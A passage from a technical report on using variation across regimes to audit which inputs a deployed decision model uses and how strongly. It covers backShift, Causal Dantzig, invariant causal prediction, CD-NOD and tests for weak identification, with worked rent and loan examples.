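A hidden input that reacts to the decision causes a different problem. Suppose the rent model also reads competitors' rents, with a coefficient of 0.5, and competitors match 40 per cent of its changes within the week. Each 1 per cent increase then leads the model to add another 0.2 per cent, and so on. backShift would report a coefficient on enquiries of 0.5 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.625 instead of 0.5, because it combines the model's rule with competitors' behaviour. Rothenhäusler's team note that no method can identify the coefficients if variables may affect themselves in this way. *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding* (2026), which uses changes in noise between domains, rules this out by assuming that observed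 variables never affect hidden ones.

### Simulated networks

Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested backShift on a simulated network with feedback, using ten regimes. They compared it with LING, which relies on the data being non-normal and assumes no hidden causes.

| Setting | backShift | LING |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 observations, no hidden causes | All links correct | Inaccurate |
| 10,000 observations, no hidden causes | All links correct | Slightly better |
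| Hidden causes present | Two false links | Worse than with 10,000 observations and no hidden causes |
| No disturbances, so all regimes are alike | No links found | Better than in the rows above |
| Disturbances at half strength | A few false links | Its best result |

When there were hidden causes, making the disturbances 50 per cent stronger removed both false links. When the regimes were all alike, the algorithm did not converge, so an auditor would have known it had failed. Weak disturbances are more dangerous because they produced false links.

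These results come from a single network. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) compared several methods on many simulated networks and found that the strength of hidden causes was one of the two largest influences on accuracy. Only backShift was largely unaffected by hidden causes, though it was perhaps less competitive when there were none.

### Cell signals and share indexes

The researchers also applied backShift to measurements of signalling molecules in single cells, taken under nine conditions with roughly 800 cells in each. Most conditions involve a reagent that acts on a known molecule, but backShift did not use that knowledge. Most of the links it found had appeared in earlier work, but five ran in the opposite direction to those reported earlier and three were new. Nobody knows the complete true network, so these figures do not give an error rate. For an auditor, a reversed link would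 be a serious mistake, because it would present an effect of the decision as its cause.

The reagents mostly changed how active a molecule was, not how much of it there was, so they may have altered **B** itself, which would leave large off-diagonal entries after the joint diagonalisation. In four of the seven conditions with a known target, the largest such entry involved that target. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the molecule PKA appeared in the largest entry for six of the seven conditions, including the one in which it was the target.

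Another test used daily returns from 2000 to 2012 on three share indexes: the Nasdaq, the S&P 500 and Germany's DAX. The researchers divided the period into 74 overlapping blocks of 61 days, without labelling the regimes. backShift placed the largest disturbance in technology shares during the dot-com crash, in American shares during the 2008 crisis, and in European shares in August 2011. LING instead showed a peak for American shares during the European debt crisis. backShift's results match the usual accounts of these events, which is encouraging, but this checks only the estimated disturbances, not the coefficients. The estimated network linked every index to every other, and the researchers considered it of little interest in itself.

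### When something disturbs the decision directly

Once **B** is known, the diagonal of each transformed difference shows how much more one regime disturbed each variable than the others did. The financial example uses this information, which would be valuable in an audit. In the rent example, the variance of *d* − 0.5*x* is 1 higher in season A than in the calm season, and 3 higher in season B. Something other than enquiries was therefore moving rents, most in season B.

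The cause could be an unlogged input that became more volatile, staff who overrode the model, or an experiment in which the operator varied prices at random. The auditor cannot tell these apart from the covariances, but now has a specific season to ask about. The estimates are only relative, so they would not reveal a hidden input that moved rents equally in every season.

If the variance of the decision's disturbance never changes, the decision's values of η are all zero and the theorem's condition fails, so backShift has no unique solution for the whole system. This may be common in audits, since a season can affect the logged inputs without changing the hidden ones.

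### Causal Dantzig: one decision and two regimes

*Causal Dantzig*, which generalised the simple ratio, suits this situation. It estimates only the decision's equation and assumes that factors outside the log disturb the decision in the same way in every regime. But it needs only two regimes, and it allows disturbances to different inputs to be correlated.

With two inputs, enquiries *x*₁ and website visits *x*₂, and no change in the averages, the method solves

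change in Cov(*x*₁, *d*) = β₁ × change in Var(*x*₁) + β₂ × change in Cov(*x*₁, *x*₂)

change in Cov(*x*₂, *d*) = β₁ × change in Cov(*x*₁, *x*₂) + β₂ × change in Var(*x*₂)

Suppose the variance of enquiries rises by 3, that of visits by 2, and the covariance between them by 1. If the model does not use visits and responds to enquiries with a coefficient of 0.5, the covariance of enquiries with *d* rises by 1.5 and that of visits with *d* by 0.5. The simple ratio for visits alone gives 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 instead of the correct value, 0. Solving both equations together gives the correct coefficients, 0.5 for enquiries and 0 for visits. The equations have a unique solution only if the regimes disturb every input enough to separate the inputs' effects.

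*Causal Dantzig* (Rothenhäusler and colleagues) illustrates the method with an outcome that depends on one variable and affects two others, while a hidden cause influences several of them. In this example, ordinary regression on the calmer regime would give the true cause a coefficient of exactly 0 and the two effects 0.43 and 0.14. Causal Dantzig, with 1,000 records from each regime, gave the true cause the correct coefficient of 1.00 and the two effects −0.04 and 0.03.

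The method needs a fair amount of data to give narrow confidence intervals. In another simulation, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true coefficient between 93 and 96 per cent of the time, but their average width was 66 with 50 records, 4.1 with 100, 0.27 with 500 and 0.18 with 1,000. Intervals from invariant causal prediction, a method that assumes no hidden causes, contained the true coefficient only 30 per cent of the time with 1,000 records.

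The choice between Causal Dantzig and an ordinary instrument depends on what changed between regimes. When the regimes differed clearly in their averages and had 20 records each, the instrument's mean squared error was 0.07, against 0.46 for Causal Dantzig. When the averages barely moved but the variance rose, and each regime had 100 records, the instrument's error was about 1,863 and Causal Dantzig's was 0.01. *Estimating Causal Effects with Hidden Confounding using Instrumental Variables and Environments* (Long, Zhu and Do, 2022) combines the two into a hybrid that improves on both. It also extends Causal Dantzig to regimes defined by a continuous variable, such as the share of self-employed workers in a district.

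The most demanding test used real yeast experiments. An early version of the method learned from the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 normal samples and in samples with one gene deleted, then predicted the effects of deletions it had not seen. Its four most confident predictions all matched strong effects in the held-out experiments. This is good evidence that its top-ranked findings can be right, but the method missed some important gene pairs among the roughly nine million possible.

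### Changes in the shape of a distribution

Variances sometimes stay the same while other features of the data change. Kivva, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments*, studied a linear system with one input, one hidden cause and no feedback. In a loan audit, it could be

income = α × wealth + *u*

credit limit = β × income + γ × wealth + ε

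where wealth is hidden, and *u*, wealth and ε are independent. If only the distribution of *u* changes between two regimes, then

β = change in average of (limit × income*ᵏ*⁻¹) / change in average of income*ᵏ*

where *k* is the smallest power whose average changes. For *k* = 1 this is the ratio of averages, and for *k* = 2 it is equivalent to the simple variance ratio. With *k* = 3, the auditor can use a season in which incomes become more lopsided but no more variable.

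The result depends on what changed:

| What differs between the two regimes | What the auditor can find |
|---|---|
| Only *u*, and the auditor knows this | β |
| Only the distribution of wealth, and the auditor knows this | β, if *u* is not normally distributed |
| One of these, but the auditor does not know which | Two candidates for β |
| Only the effect of wealth on income or on the limit | β, under further conditions on the shape of the distributions |
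| Both *u* and the distribution of wealth | Nothing that settles β |

For example, suppose α = 1, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2. If only the distribution of wealth changes, the formula above gives β + γ/α = 0.7, and a correction that uses the shape of *u* reduces this to 0.5, the value of β. An auditor who did not know which distribution had changed would have to report both values.

In the last row, recovering the coefficient is provably impossible. Swapping the roles of wealth and *u* gives a different model, with a coefficient of 0.7, that generates exactly the same records in both regimes, so neither more data nor higher powers can distinguish the two models. This case may be more common than the others, because a recession would probably change both distributions.

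Kivva and colleagues tested their estimators only on synthetic data. The estimates approached the true value as the samples grew, while regression remained biased. In small samples, however, their estimates varied more than those from regression. With one type of noise, the algorithm chose the wrong power until the sample was large.

An auditor with only one regime can sometimes also use the shape of the data's distribution. Jiang (2025) proved in *Identification and Estimation of Simultaneous Equation Models Using Higher-Order Cumulant Restrictions* that lopsidedness alone can identify the coefficients even when the equations share hidden causes, provided those causes are symmetrically distributed and each equation also has a lopsided disturbance of its own. As with variances, the auditor still has to decide which equation is which.

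### Many variables without labelled regimes

Zou, Li and Lin (2026), in *Using Heteroscedasticity for Causal Discovery under Hidden Confounding*, extended Lewbel's approach from one input to a whole network. Their method, CHARGE, replaces labelled regimes with auxiliary variables, such as features of an applicant's district, that predict how much each main variable varies. It makes two main assumptions:

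- The auxiliary variables are unrelated to the product of any two different error terms. As in Lewbel's method, hidden causes must link the variables equally strongly whatever the values of the auxiliaries.
- Each main variable's error variance depends on the auxiliaries in its own distinct way. This requires at least as many auxiliary variables as main ones.

An auditor can use the data to test the assumption about distinct patterns, but only by accepting the assumption about hidden causes. The method also assumes there is no feedback, so it would suit loan applications better than weekly rents.

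CHARGE first finds the variables that affect no others. Such a variable's own changes in variance do not spread to the rest of the network, which leaves a recognisable pattern in the covariances. The method removes these variables and repeats the search until it has the full causal order. It then works from the earliest causes to their effects, constructing instruments from the auxiliary variables and the errors it has already recovered.

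The researchers simulated 10 main variables, 20 auxiliary variables and 3 hidden causes. Every auxiliary variable affected every main variable directly, so none was a valid ordinary instrument. CHARGE recovered the network almost perfectly, except when the variables formed a chain and the sample was small. For chains, its coefficient estimates became much more accurate as the sample grew from 1,000 to 2,000. The simulated data satisfied both assumptions by design, so they do not show how well CHARGE works when the hidden causes change.

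Zou and colleagues also analysed 20 mouse genes, with 40 genetic markers as auxiliary variables. They estimated separate networks for 143 lean and 144 obese mice. Some links agreed with published biology, but the true network is unknown and the samples were far smaller than chains needed in the simulation.

### What deployment logs would have to contain

The evidence for these methods comes from simulations, biological data and share prices. None of these studies applied them to the logs of a deployed AI model.

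| Method | Variation it needs | Feedback allowed? | What must not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| backShift | Three regimes that disturb every variable, including the decision | Yes, below the limit | All coefficients and the background |
| Causal Dantzig | Two regimes that disturb every input | Yes | All coefficients, the hidden inputs' direct effect on the decision, and their covariance with the inputs' other causes |
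| Kivva and colleagues' method | Two regimes with a single difference | No | Everything else |
| CHARGE | At least one auxiliary variable for each main variable | No | The hidden links, at all values of the auxiliaries |

All four methods need numerical variables with additive effects. A deployment log of incomes, enquiries and prices could meet this requirement. The text of an application has no variance until it is converted to numbers, and the results would then depend on the method of conversion.

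Both backShift and Causal Dantzig also require the influence of hidden causes to be stable across regimes. An auditor could look for evidence of this outside the log. For example, if published figures show that competitors' rents were no more volatile in the turbulent seasons than in the others, one likely hidden cause was probably stable.

backShift also requires that disturbances are not coordinated. Suppose that in seasons A and B the event that unsettles demand also unsettles the hidden inputs, so that the covariance between them rises from 0.3 to 0.8. backShift would then estimate the response coefficient as 0.72 instead of 0.5, and with only three regimes it would give no warning. Regimes with unrelated causes are safer than three versions of the same boom. A conference that fills the town's hotels, a fault on the building's website and a software error that adds random amounts to the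 rents would each disturb mainly one variable.

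## Finding the inputs whose relation to the decision stays the same

The covariance methods estimate how strongly each input affects the decision, but an auditor may first want to know which of the logged columns the model uses at all. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) showed how to find out by looking for invariance, meaning that the decision's distribution, given a set of inputs, is the same in every regime. The method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), relies on the fact that an unchanged model treats the same inputs in the same way wherever it runs. If the auditor leaves out an input that matters, or uses a stand-in for it, the relation between the chosen inputs and the decision will usually shift when the distribution of the inputs does.

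### Testing every set of inputs

The method has three steps:

1. List every possible set of candidate inputs, including the set with nothing in it.
2. For each set, test whether the decision's relation to it is the same in every regime. Reject the set if the test finds a difference at a chosen error rate, such as 5 per cent.
3. Report the inputs that appear in every set that passed.

For a linear model, "the same relation" means the same regression coefficients and errors with the same distribution. Peters and his co-authors proposed two tests. The slower one fits a regression to all regimes but one, uses it to predict the decisions in that one, and rejects the set of inputs if the predictions are worse than chance would explain. The faster one fits a single regression to the whole log and checks whether its errors have the same average and variance in each regime.

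Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026) point out in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* that the faster test can miss a change in the coefficients. Suppose an input has an average of zero and the same variance in two equally long regimes, and its slope is 0.4 in one and 0.6 in the other. The single regression has a slope of 0.5, and its errors have the same average and variance in both regimes, so the test will pass the set however long the log is.

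### A loan model with three candidate inputs

Take a model that sets credit limits by the rule

limit = 0.5 × income + ε

where ε is again the combined effect of the hidden inputs. Here they are unrelated to income and equally variable every year. The log has three candidate columns:

- **Income**, which the model uses.
- **Postcode**, which appears in the log as the average income in the applicant's area. The model ignores it, but it predicts income, because each applicant's income is the area's average plus a personal difference.
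- **A manual-review flag**, which staff add after the decision. It is a priority number, equal to the limit plus an unrelated amount that depends on the reviewer.

In a base year, postcode and the personal difference each have variance 1, and ε and the reviewer's part each have variance 0.5. In an expansion year, the bank opens branches in very rich and very poor areas, which raises the variance of postcode to 3. In a boom year, the mix of areas is the same as in the base year, but incomes within each area spread out, which raises the variance of the personal difference to 3.

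Each cell in the table gives the regression coefficients, in the order of the inputs named, followed by the variance of the errors.

| Set of inputs | Base year | Expansion year | Boom year | Passes base and expansion | Passes all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | error 1 | error 1.5 | error 1.5 | No | No |
| Income | 0.5; error 0.5 | 0.5; error 0.5 | 0.5; error 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Postcode | 0.5; error 0.75 | 0.5; error 0.75 | 0.5; error 1.25 | Yes | No |
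| Flag | 0.67; error 0.33 | 0.75; error 0.38 | 0.75; error 0.38 | No | No |
| Income, postcode | 0.5, 0; error 0.5 | 0.5, 0; error 0.5 | 0.5, 0; error 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Income, flag | 0.25, 0.5; error 0.25 | 0.25, 0.5; error 0.25 | 0.25, 0.5; error 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Postcode, flag | 0.2, 0.6; error 0.3 | 0.2, 0.6; error 0.3 | 0.14, 0.71; error 0.36 | Yes | No |
| All three | 0.25, 0, 0.5; error 0.25 | 0.25, 0, 0.5; error 0.25 | 0.25, 0, 0.5; error 0.25 | Yes | Yes |

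With only the base and expansion years, six of the eight sets pass. Postcode passes by itself because the expansion changed which areas the applicants came from, but not how incomes vary within an area. Income also passes by itself. Those two sets share no inputs, so the method reports none.

In the boom year, the coefficient on postcode is still 0.5, but the variance of the errors rises from 0.75 to 1.25, so postcode now fails. Income is the only input that appears in every set that still passes, so the method now reports income alone. The base and boom years would have been enough to reach this result without the expansion year.

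Regression on all three columns would have misled the auditor in every year. It gives income a coefficient of 0.25 and the flag 0.5, although the flag did not exist when the model made its decision. The sets that combine income with the flag pass because the reviewers behaved consistently. If new reviewers set priorities more erratically, raising the variance of their contribution from 0.5 to 2, the coefficient on the flag would drop to 0.2 and those sets would fail.

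Patel (2026) proves in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that this pattern is general. If the regimes differ enough, the sets that pass are exactly those that contain every direct cause of the outcome and none of its effects. Differing enough means that the regimes change how the outcome produces its effects, as the new reviewers did, and also disturb each direct cause in a way that the other causes do not account for. Unused columns such as postcode can still appear in sets that pass, so an auditor should not read such a set as a list of drivers.

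### What the guarantee covers

If the test wrongly rejects a stable relation at most 5 per cent of the time, ICP has at most a 5 per cent chance of reporting any input that the model does not use. The inputs that the model does use form one of the sets tested, and that set passes with a probability of at least 95 per cent. ICP reports only inputs that belong to every set that passed, so when this set passes, the model uses every reported input. The guarantee holds however many sets the auditor tests, because it depends only on the result for this one set.

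The guarantee does not limit how often the method leaves out inputs that the model uses. With only the base and expansion years, for example, it leaves out income. ICP can therefore support a finding that a lender's model uses postcode, but it cannot show that the model does not use it.

The method also gives a range for each coefficient, wide enough to cover the confidence intervals from every set that passed. With a 5 per cent error rate at each step, these ranges contain the true coefficients at least 90 per cent of the time. The ranges can be too wide to be useful. In the two-year log, the range for income includes both 0.5, from the set with income alone, and 0, from the set with postcode alone.

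Peters and colleagues checked the error rate in 100 simulated settings with 1,000 datasets each. ICP kept false reports to the intended 5 per cent, while competing methods' error rates reached 40 per cent or more. ICP was less good at recovering the complete set of causes, doing best in 23 settings, compared with 54 for a method that exploits non-normal data.

The simulations used linear relations, for which reliable tests exist. When Patel tried tests that allow any shape of relation, two natural designs wrongly rejected stable relations 49 and 100 per cent of the time, when the intended rate was 5 per cent. The design Patel eventually chose was better but still rejected stable relations too often. Such mistakes can produce false findings. For example, if the loan auditor's test wrongly rejected the two sets that contain income without postcode, the method would report both income and postcode.

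### When the method reports nothing

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, note that ICP's output easily shrinks to nothing when the regimes do not disturb enough of the inputs. An auditor can usually find out why by looking at which sets passed:

- **The set with no inputs passed.** The decisions had much the same distribution in every regime, or the log was too short to show a difference. With a single regime, this happens except by chance.
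- **The sets that passed have no input in common.** The auditor can still draw a conclusion. In the two-year loan log, every set that passed contains income or postcode, so the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model uses at least one of them.
- **Every set failed.** Something is wrong with the log, the model or the test.

Columns that the bank calculated from the decision cause an avoidable version of the second problem. Suppose the log includes a monthly repayment that is always 2 per cent of the limit. The repayment predicts the limit perfectly in every regime, so the set containing only the repayment passes, and that set does not include income. Two copies of the same input, such as income in euros and in dollars, cause the same problem. An auditor should remove duplicates and anything that staff or software added after the decision.

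With unlimited data, an extra regime can only add inputs to the report. But splitting a fixed log into more regimes leaves fewer records in each, which makes real differences harder to detect. Peters and his co-authors show that an analyst can divide a log by any variable that the outcome does not influence, not just by season or city, provided that no hidden cause interferes.

Their example used records of 4,739 American school pupils and asked what determines whether a pupil earns a degree. They split the pupils into those who lived within 10 miles of a four-year college and those who lived further away. Of the 8,192 possible sets of inputs, 1,565 passed the test. Only two inputs, the pupil's test score and whether the father had a college degree, had a clear effect in every set that passed. Nobody knows the true causes, so the result illustrates the method but doesn't test it. It is still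 the closest of their examples to an audit, because the outcome is yes-or-no and the data didn't come from an experiment.

### What is different about auditing a model

A frozen model, one that its operator has not retrained or reconfigured, gives the same decision for the same inputs in every season and city. Invariance therefore holds by construction if the log contains all the model's inputs, whereas in economics or biology it is an assumption about people or cells. A sound test of invariance will reject the set of inputs that the model uses no more often than the test's stated error rate.

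The failure of every set is therefore informative. There may be a hidden input, the operator may have changed the model, or the test may have assumed something false, such as a straight-line relation when the rule is curved. A complete changelog can rule out a changed model, and a more flexible test can fit a curved rule. If every set still fails, the auditor has good reason to ask the operator which inputs are missing.

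A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. The loan model has hidden inputs, yet income passes in all three years because those inputs are unrelated to income and vary equally every year. Patel stresses that a pass also applies only where the regimes overlap. If everyone in one city earns more than anyone in another, the auditor can't compare the limits of applicants who have the same income but live in different cities.

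Feedback can also make every set fail when there are hidden inputs. In the rent-setting example, the regression slope and the variance of rents both changed when outside demand became more variable. Neither the set containing only enquiries nor the empty set would pass, even though the model had not changed. ICP is therefore better suited to loan applications than to weekly rents.

In their yeast experiments, Peters and colleagues predicted which genes affect which others. If no set of inputs fitted a gene's data well, they treated this as a warning and discarded the results for that gene. Six of the eight remaining predictions were correct. Random guessing would be right 9 per cent of the time, and none of the other methods they tried got more than two out of eight. When they relaxed the requirement for a good fit, 9 of the method's 21 predictions were correct. This suggests that an auditor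 should distrust any list of inputs from a log in which no set fits well.

When ordinary regression is enough, ICP adds only a check that the relation is stable. It is more useful when the auditor cannot tell which columns came after the decision, or when an unused column is correlated with a hidden input. In the second case, regression would give the unused column a nonzero coefficient, but ICP's guarantee still holds as long as the hidden input is unrelated to the other inputs the model uses and has the same distribution in every regime.

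None of these studies applied ICP to the logs of a deployed AI model. *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations* (2026) runs a similar test on relations that researchers elicited by asking language models about different populations. This requires query access, and the relations are between clinical variables, not between a model's inputs and its decisions.

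### How a hidden cause can implicate the wrong input

The guarantee fails if a hidden input is related to the inputs that the model uses. Suppose the loan model also uses savings, which the log omits, and adds 0.4 times their value to the limit. For simplicity, assume an applicant's savings equal the amount by which their income exceeds the average for their postcode.

The coefficient on income alone is now 0.7 in the base year and 0.6 in the expansion year, so income fails. Postcode alone passes because its coefficient is 0.5 in both years and the errors are equally variable. Every other set that passes also contains postcode, so the method reports that postcode drives the limit, even though the model does not use it. With the boom year added, the method still wrongly reports postcode, along with income.

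Peters and his co-authors prove that a weaker guarantee often still holds. Under certain conditions, anything the method reports influences the outcome at least indirectly. The finding about postcode might be true in that sense, if living in a richer area raises people's earnings. It would still be false as a statement about what the model reads. The redlining example depended on the same distinction.

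Another version of ICP allows for hidden causes that the regimes do not affect. It cannot use ordinary regression, so it tries a grid of possible coefficients, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Causal Dantzig, which compares covariances, tolerates many such hidden causes with far less computation.

### Why the search is hard

Three candidate inputs form 8 sets, 13 form 8,192, and 30 form more than a billion. For the yeast data, Peters and his co-authors had to narrow thousands of genes to ten candidates for each target and test only sets of up to three. If the narrowing drops a real cause, that cause becomes a hidden input.

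Gu and colleagues proved in January 2025 that the task is NP-hard even in its simplest version, with linear relations, two regimes and exact knowledge of every variance and covariance. This version asks whether any set of inputs has the same coefficients in both regimes, with at least one of them nonzero. NP-hard means that a fast method for solving it would also solve a huge class of problems for which nobody has a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, so a better algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty.

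The proof converts a standard puzzle, 3SAT, into an invariance problem. In 3SAT, the task is to choose true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause is a statement such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Seven of the eight possible combinations of a clause's three values satisfy it. Gu and his co-authors create one input for each of those seven, plus one extra input for the whole puzzle. They use the covariances in the second regime to encode which choices contradict each other. A set of inputs then has the same non-zero coefficients in both regimes only if it contains the extra input and one choice for each clause, with no contradictions. Finding an invariant set would therefore solve the puzzle.

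The problem is hard even when the covariances are known exactly, so more data would not help. It is also hard when only one invariant set exists, or when an approximate answer is enough. But the proof concerns the worst case, and real logs may be easier. An auditor with a dozen columns can test every subset. The search is also unnecessary when the log contains every input and no misleading columns, because the full set of columns then passes the test.

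### Faster methods and their extra conditions

Gu and his co-authors also propose an estimator that avoids the full search. It fits one regression to all the inputs, with a penalty on each. To set the penalty for an input, the analyst looks at every set of at most *k* inputs that contains it and finds the set whose predictions vary least between regimes. The more they vary even in that set, the larger the penalty. With enough data and a large enough penalty, the estimator recovers the right coefficients under these conditions:

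- Each input that the model uses belongs to some set of at most *k* inputs whose coefficients are the same in every regime. For *k* = 1, it is enough that the inputs the model uses are uncorrelated with each other in every regime.
- Any set that contains a misleading column, meaning one correlated with ε, has different coefficients in at least two regimes.

An auditor cannot confirm these conditions in advance, because they depend on which inputs the model uses. In the loan example, the review flag is a misleading column, and the second condition fails until the reviewers change their behaviour.

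The researchers tested the estimator with *k* = 2 on daily share returns. For one property company, American Tower, the estimator's lowest R² across four later periods averaged 0.13, compared with −0.15 for Causal Dantzig. This is evidence that the estimator's predictions hold up better when conditions change. The comparison does not test whether the estimator found the true causes, because nobody knows them for share prices.

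Zhang and colleagues still search exactly, but more efficiently. For each input, they look for the most stable set of inputs that excludes it. If even that set is clearly unstable, the excluded input must be a cause. Their optimisation technique rules out whole families of sets without testing each one and bounds how far its answer can be from the best possible. In their experiments, the method found more true causes than ICP while keeping false ones to the intended rate. Some searches will still be slow because the problem remains NP-hard. The main version also assumes linear relations and no hidden common causes.

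### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), from 2019, uses the same idea to train a predictive model instead of auditing one. It looks for features for which the same prediction rule is best in every regime. With too few regimes, misleading features can meet this requirement. In all three years of the loan example, the best rule based on income and the review flag is 0.25 × income + 0.5 × flag, and it predicts limits better than income alone. IRM would therefore keep the flag, and its predictions would get worse once the reviewers changed. ICP avoids this error because it reports only the inputs that all the passing sets share. Zhang and his co-authors add that the practical version of IRM is sensitive to its starting values and settings.

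### CD-NOD: using independent changes to find direction

ICP looks for causes of one outcome and needs the relation to that outcome to stay fixed. CD-NOD, from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes*, tries to recover the links between all the variables, and it allows the relations themselves to change. It works in stages:

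1. Add a column that gives the regime or the date. Start with a link between every pair of columns, and remove a link if the two columns are unrelated once some group of other columns is held fixed. If a link remains between the regime column and a variable, that variable's own mechanism changed.
2. Use relations that stayed the same to find the direction of some links. If the regime changes incomes, and limits are unrelated to the regime once income is held fixed, then income drives the limit.
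3. Where two linked variables both have changing mechanisms, work out the direction from whether the changes are independent.

The last stage relies on the idea that a cause and the rule that turns it into an effect usually change for separate reasons. For example, the economy alters people's incomes, while the bank alters its lending rule. Regressing the cause on the effect mixes the two together. Between the base and boom years of the loan example, the variance of income rises from 2 to 4, while the slope of limits on income stays at 0.5. In the backward direction, this change in incomes alone raises both the variance of limits, from 1 to 1.5, and the slope of income on limits, from 1 to 1.33.

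If the bank also changes its rule sometimes, for reasons unrelated to incomes, the forward quantities will change independently, while the backward ones will tend to change together. CD-NOD measures how closely the changes are related in each direction and picks the direction where they are less related. If a bank tightens its rule whenever incomes fall, the changes will be related in both directions. CD-NOD then infers that something outside the log affects both incomes and the rule, and does not pick a direction.

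Timestamps often show the direction of a link in an audit, so the first stage may be more useful than the last. A link between the date and the decision would suggest that the rule or a hidden input had changed, and nobody would have to divide the log into regimes beforehand. Auditing a model that changes is a larger problem.

CD-NOD assumes that there is no feedback and that any hidden common cause stays fixed within a regime. Its tests become slow on long logs because computing time grows with the cube of the number of records. Huang and colleagues tried it on simulated data, brain scans and share prices, but not on the decisions of an AI model.

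The method also assumes that every variable has some randomness of its own, which is a particular problem for software. Suppose the loan model had no hidden inputs, so that the limit was exactly half of income. With income held fixed, the limit could not vary, so it would appear unrelated to the review flag, and the method would delete the real link between them. With the limit held fixed, income could not vary either, so the method would also delete the link between income and the regime, which it needs to find the direction. Ordinary regression would recover the rule exactly from the same log.

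## Weak identification, wrongly dated regimes and how to test for them

Methods that compare regimes work only if the regimes differ measurably. When they barely differ, the response coefficient may be identified in principle, but the estimate rests on so little variation that ordinary error bars are misleading, a problem econometricians call weak identification. The auditor may also have misplaced the boundary between calm and turbulent weeks. Depending on how the auditor chose the boundary, this mistake can be harmless or can produce a precise but wrong estimate.

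### A denominator close to zero

The simple variance ratio divides the change in the covariance of enquiries and rents by the change in the variance of enquiries. When the variance of outside demand rose from 1 to 4 in the rent example, the denominator was 1.33. With 50 weeks in each season, the denominator's typical sampling error is about 0.48, so its estimate is unlikely to be near zero.

Now suppose the variance of demand had risen only from 1 to 1.1. The true denominator would be 0.04, and the typical error in its estimate would be 0.26. The estimate would be slightly positive in some logs and slightly negative in others, so dividing by it could give almost any coefficient. To measure this denominator with the same relative error as the first, the auditor would need about 13,000 weeks (250 years) of data from each season.

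Lewis worked out how the estimates behave in such cases. Ordinary error bars assume that estimates follow a normal distribution around the true value, which is roughly right when the denominator is far from zero. When the change in variance is no larger than its sampling error, the estimate is a ratio of two correlated normal quantities, and extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. The bootstrap, a common remedy that resamples the log to obtain error bars, doesn't work either. If the variance did not change at all and the data were normal, the estimates in the rent example would scatter around −0.25, the ordinary regression slope, and would therefore have the same bias that the method was meant to remove.

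Identification can also be weak when the variances change a lot but nearly in proportion. If the variances of demand and the hidden inputs rise by factors of 4 and 3.9, the full equations identify the coefficient in principle, but distinguishing the two factors would require a very long log.

### Lewis's tests for weak identification

For the simple ratio, Lewis adapts the first-stage F statistic that researchers use to check ordinary instruments. Here it measures the change in the input's variance relative to sampling error. If F exceeds 23.11, or 23 as a rule of thumb, an analyst can rule out, at the 5 per cent level, a bias of more than a tenth of a worst-case benchmark. To rule out a bias of more than a twentieth, F must exceed 37.42. The better-known threshold of 10 assumes errors with constant variance, which makes little sense for a method that relies on changes in variance.

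In the rent example, if only demand becomes more variable, 50 weeks of data from each season would give an F-statistic of about 9. The auditor would need about 125 weeks from each season to reach 23.

A high F does not show that the hidden inputs stayed equally variable. If both variances rise from 1 to 4, 50 weeks in each season give an F of about 29, which passes, but the simple ratio is −0.25. An auditor who checked only F would report the wrong sign. Calculating the second ratio as well, the change in the variance of rents divided by the change in covariance, would reveal the problem, because it is −2.5 here and the two ratios differ.

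For the full equations, Lewis uses a two-step procedure. The analyst first calculates a robust interval, which is valid however weak the identification is, but has lower coverage than usual, such as 85 per cent. The analyst then calculates an ordinary 95 per cent interval. If the ordinary interval contains the robust one, the analyst can use the ordinary interval, and its true coverage should be at least 85 per cent.

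### Daily and half-hourly data on the same announcements

Lewis applied these tests to Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson's study of how news about US monetary policy affects forward interest rates, the rates that bond prices imply for a future date. The study compared days with policy announcements to ordinary days. F was 8.15 when the news was measured by the change in the two-year Treasury yield over the whole day, and 6,892 when it was measured by the change in a combination of interest rates over 30 minutes.

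| Measure of policy news | Forward rate | Estimated effect | Ordinary interval | Robust interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | Nominal | −0.31 | −5.12 to 4.50 | −48.95 to 1.50 |
| Daily | Real | 0.95 | 0.60 to 1.30 | −59.05 to 2.36 |
| 30 minutes | Nominal | 1.07 | 0.14 to 2.01 | 0.25 to 3.49 |
| 30 minutes | Real | 0.97 | 0.41 to 1.53 | 0.50 to 2.46 |

An analyst using ordinary error bars would have reported a precise positive effect from the daily data on real rates, but the robust interval for the same data includes zero and extends to −59. With the 30-minute measure, the ordinary and robust intervals both exclude zero.

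The likely reason is that little else happens in the half-hour around an announcement. In the 30-minute data, the variance of the policy disturbance was about 40 times as large on announcement days, while that of the other disturbance less than doubled. Over a whole day, other news reduces this contrast. The length of the window may not explain the entire difference, because the two measures also use different interest rates.

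The same dilution would affect a deployment log. Suppose that a pricing model's enquiries are equally variable in every half-hour of an eight-hour day, except that events such as the release of university admissions results each make one half-hour 40 times as variable. If the half-hours are unrelated, one such event raises the variance of that day's total by a factor of 3.4, of a five-day week's total by 1.5, and of a four-week total by 1.12. An auditor with exact times could compare a few dozen such half-hours with ordinary ones, but in monthly totals the same events would leave almost no difference in variance to use. Researchers who request data under the Digital Services Act have to show that they need it, and they could cite this dilution as a reason to request the time of every decision and input.

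### Testing every candidate value

Error bars are built around an estimate, so they are unreliable when the estimate is. In 1949 the statisticians Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin proposed testing each possible value of the coefficient and keeping those the test does not reject.

For the simple ratio in the rent example, the auditor picks a candidate *b* and calculates *d* − *bx*, which would be the effect of the hidden inputs if *b* were right. The covariance of *d* − *bx* with enquiries should then be the same in both seasons. If the two covariances differ by more than sampling error explains, the auditor rejects *b*. The test doesn't divide by the change in variance, so it stays valid even when that change is close to zero.

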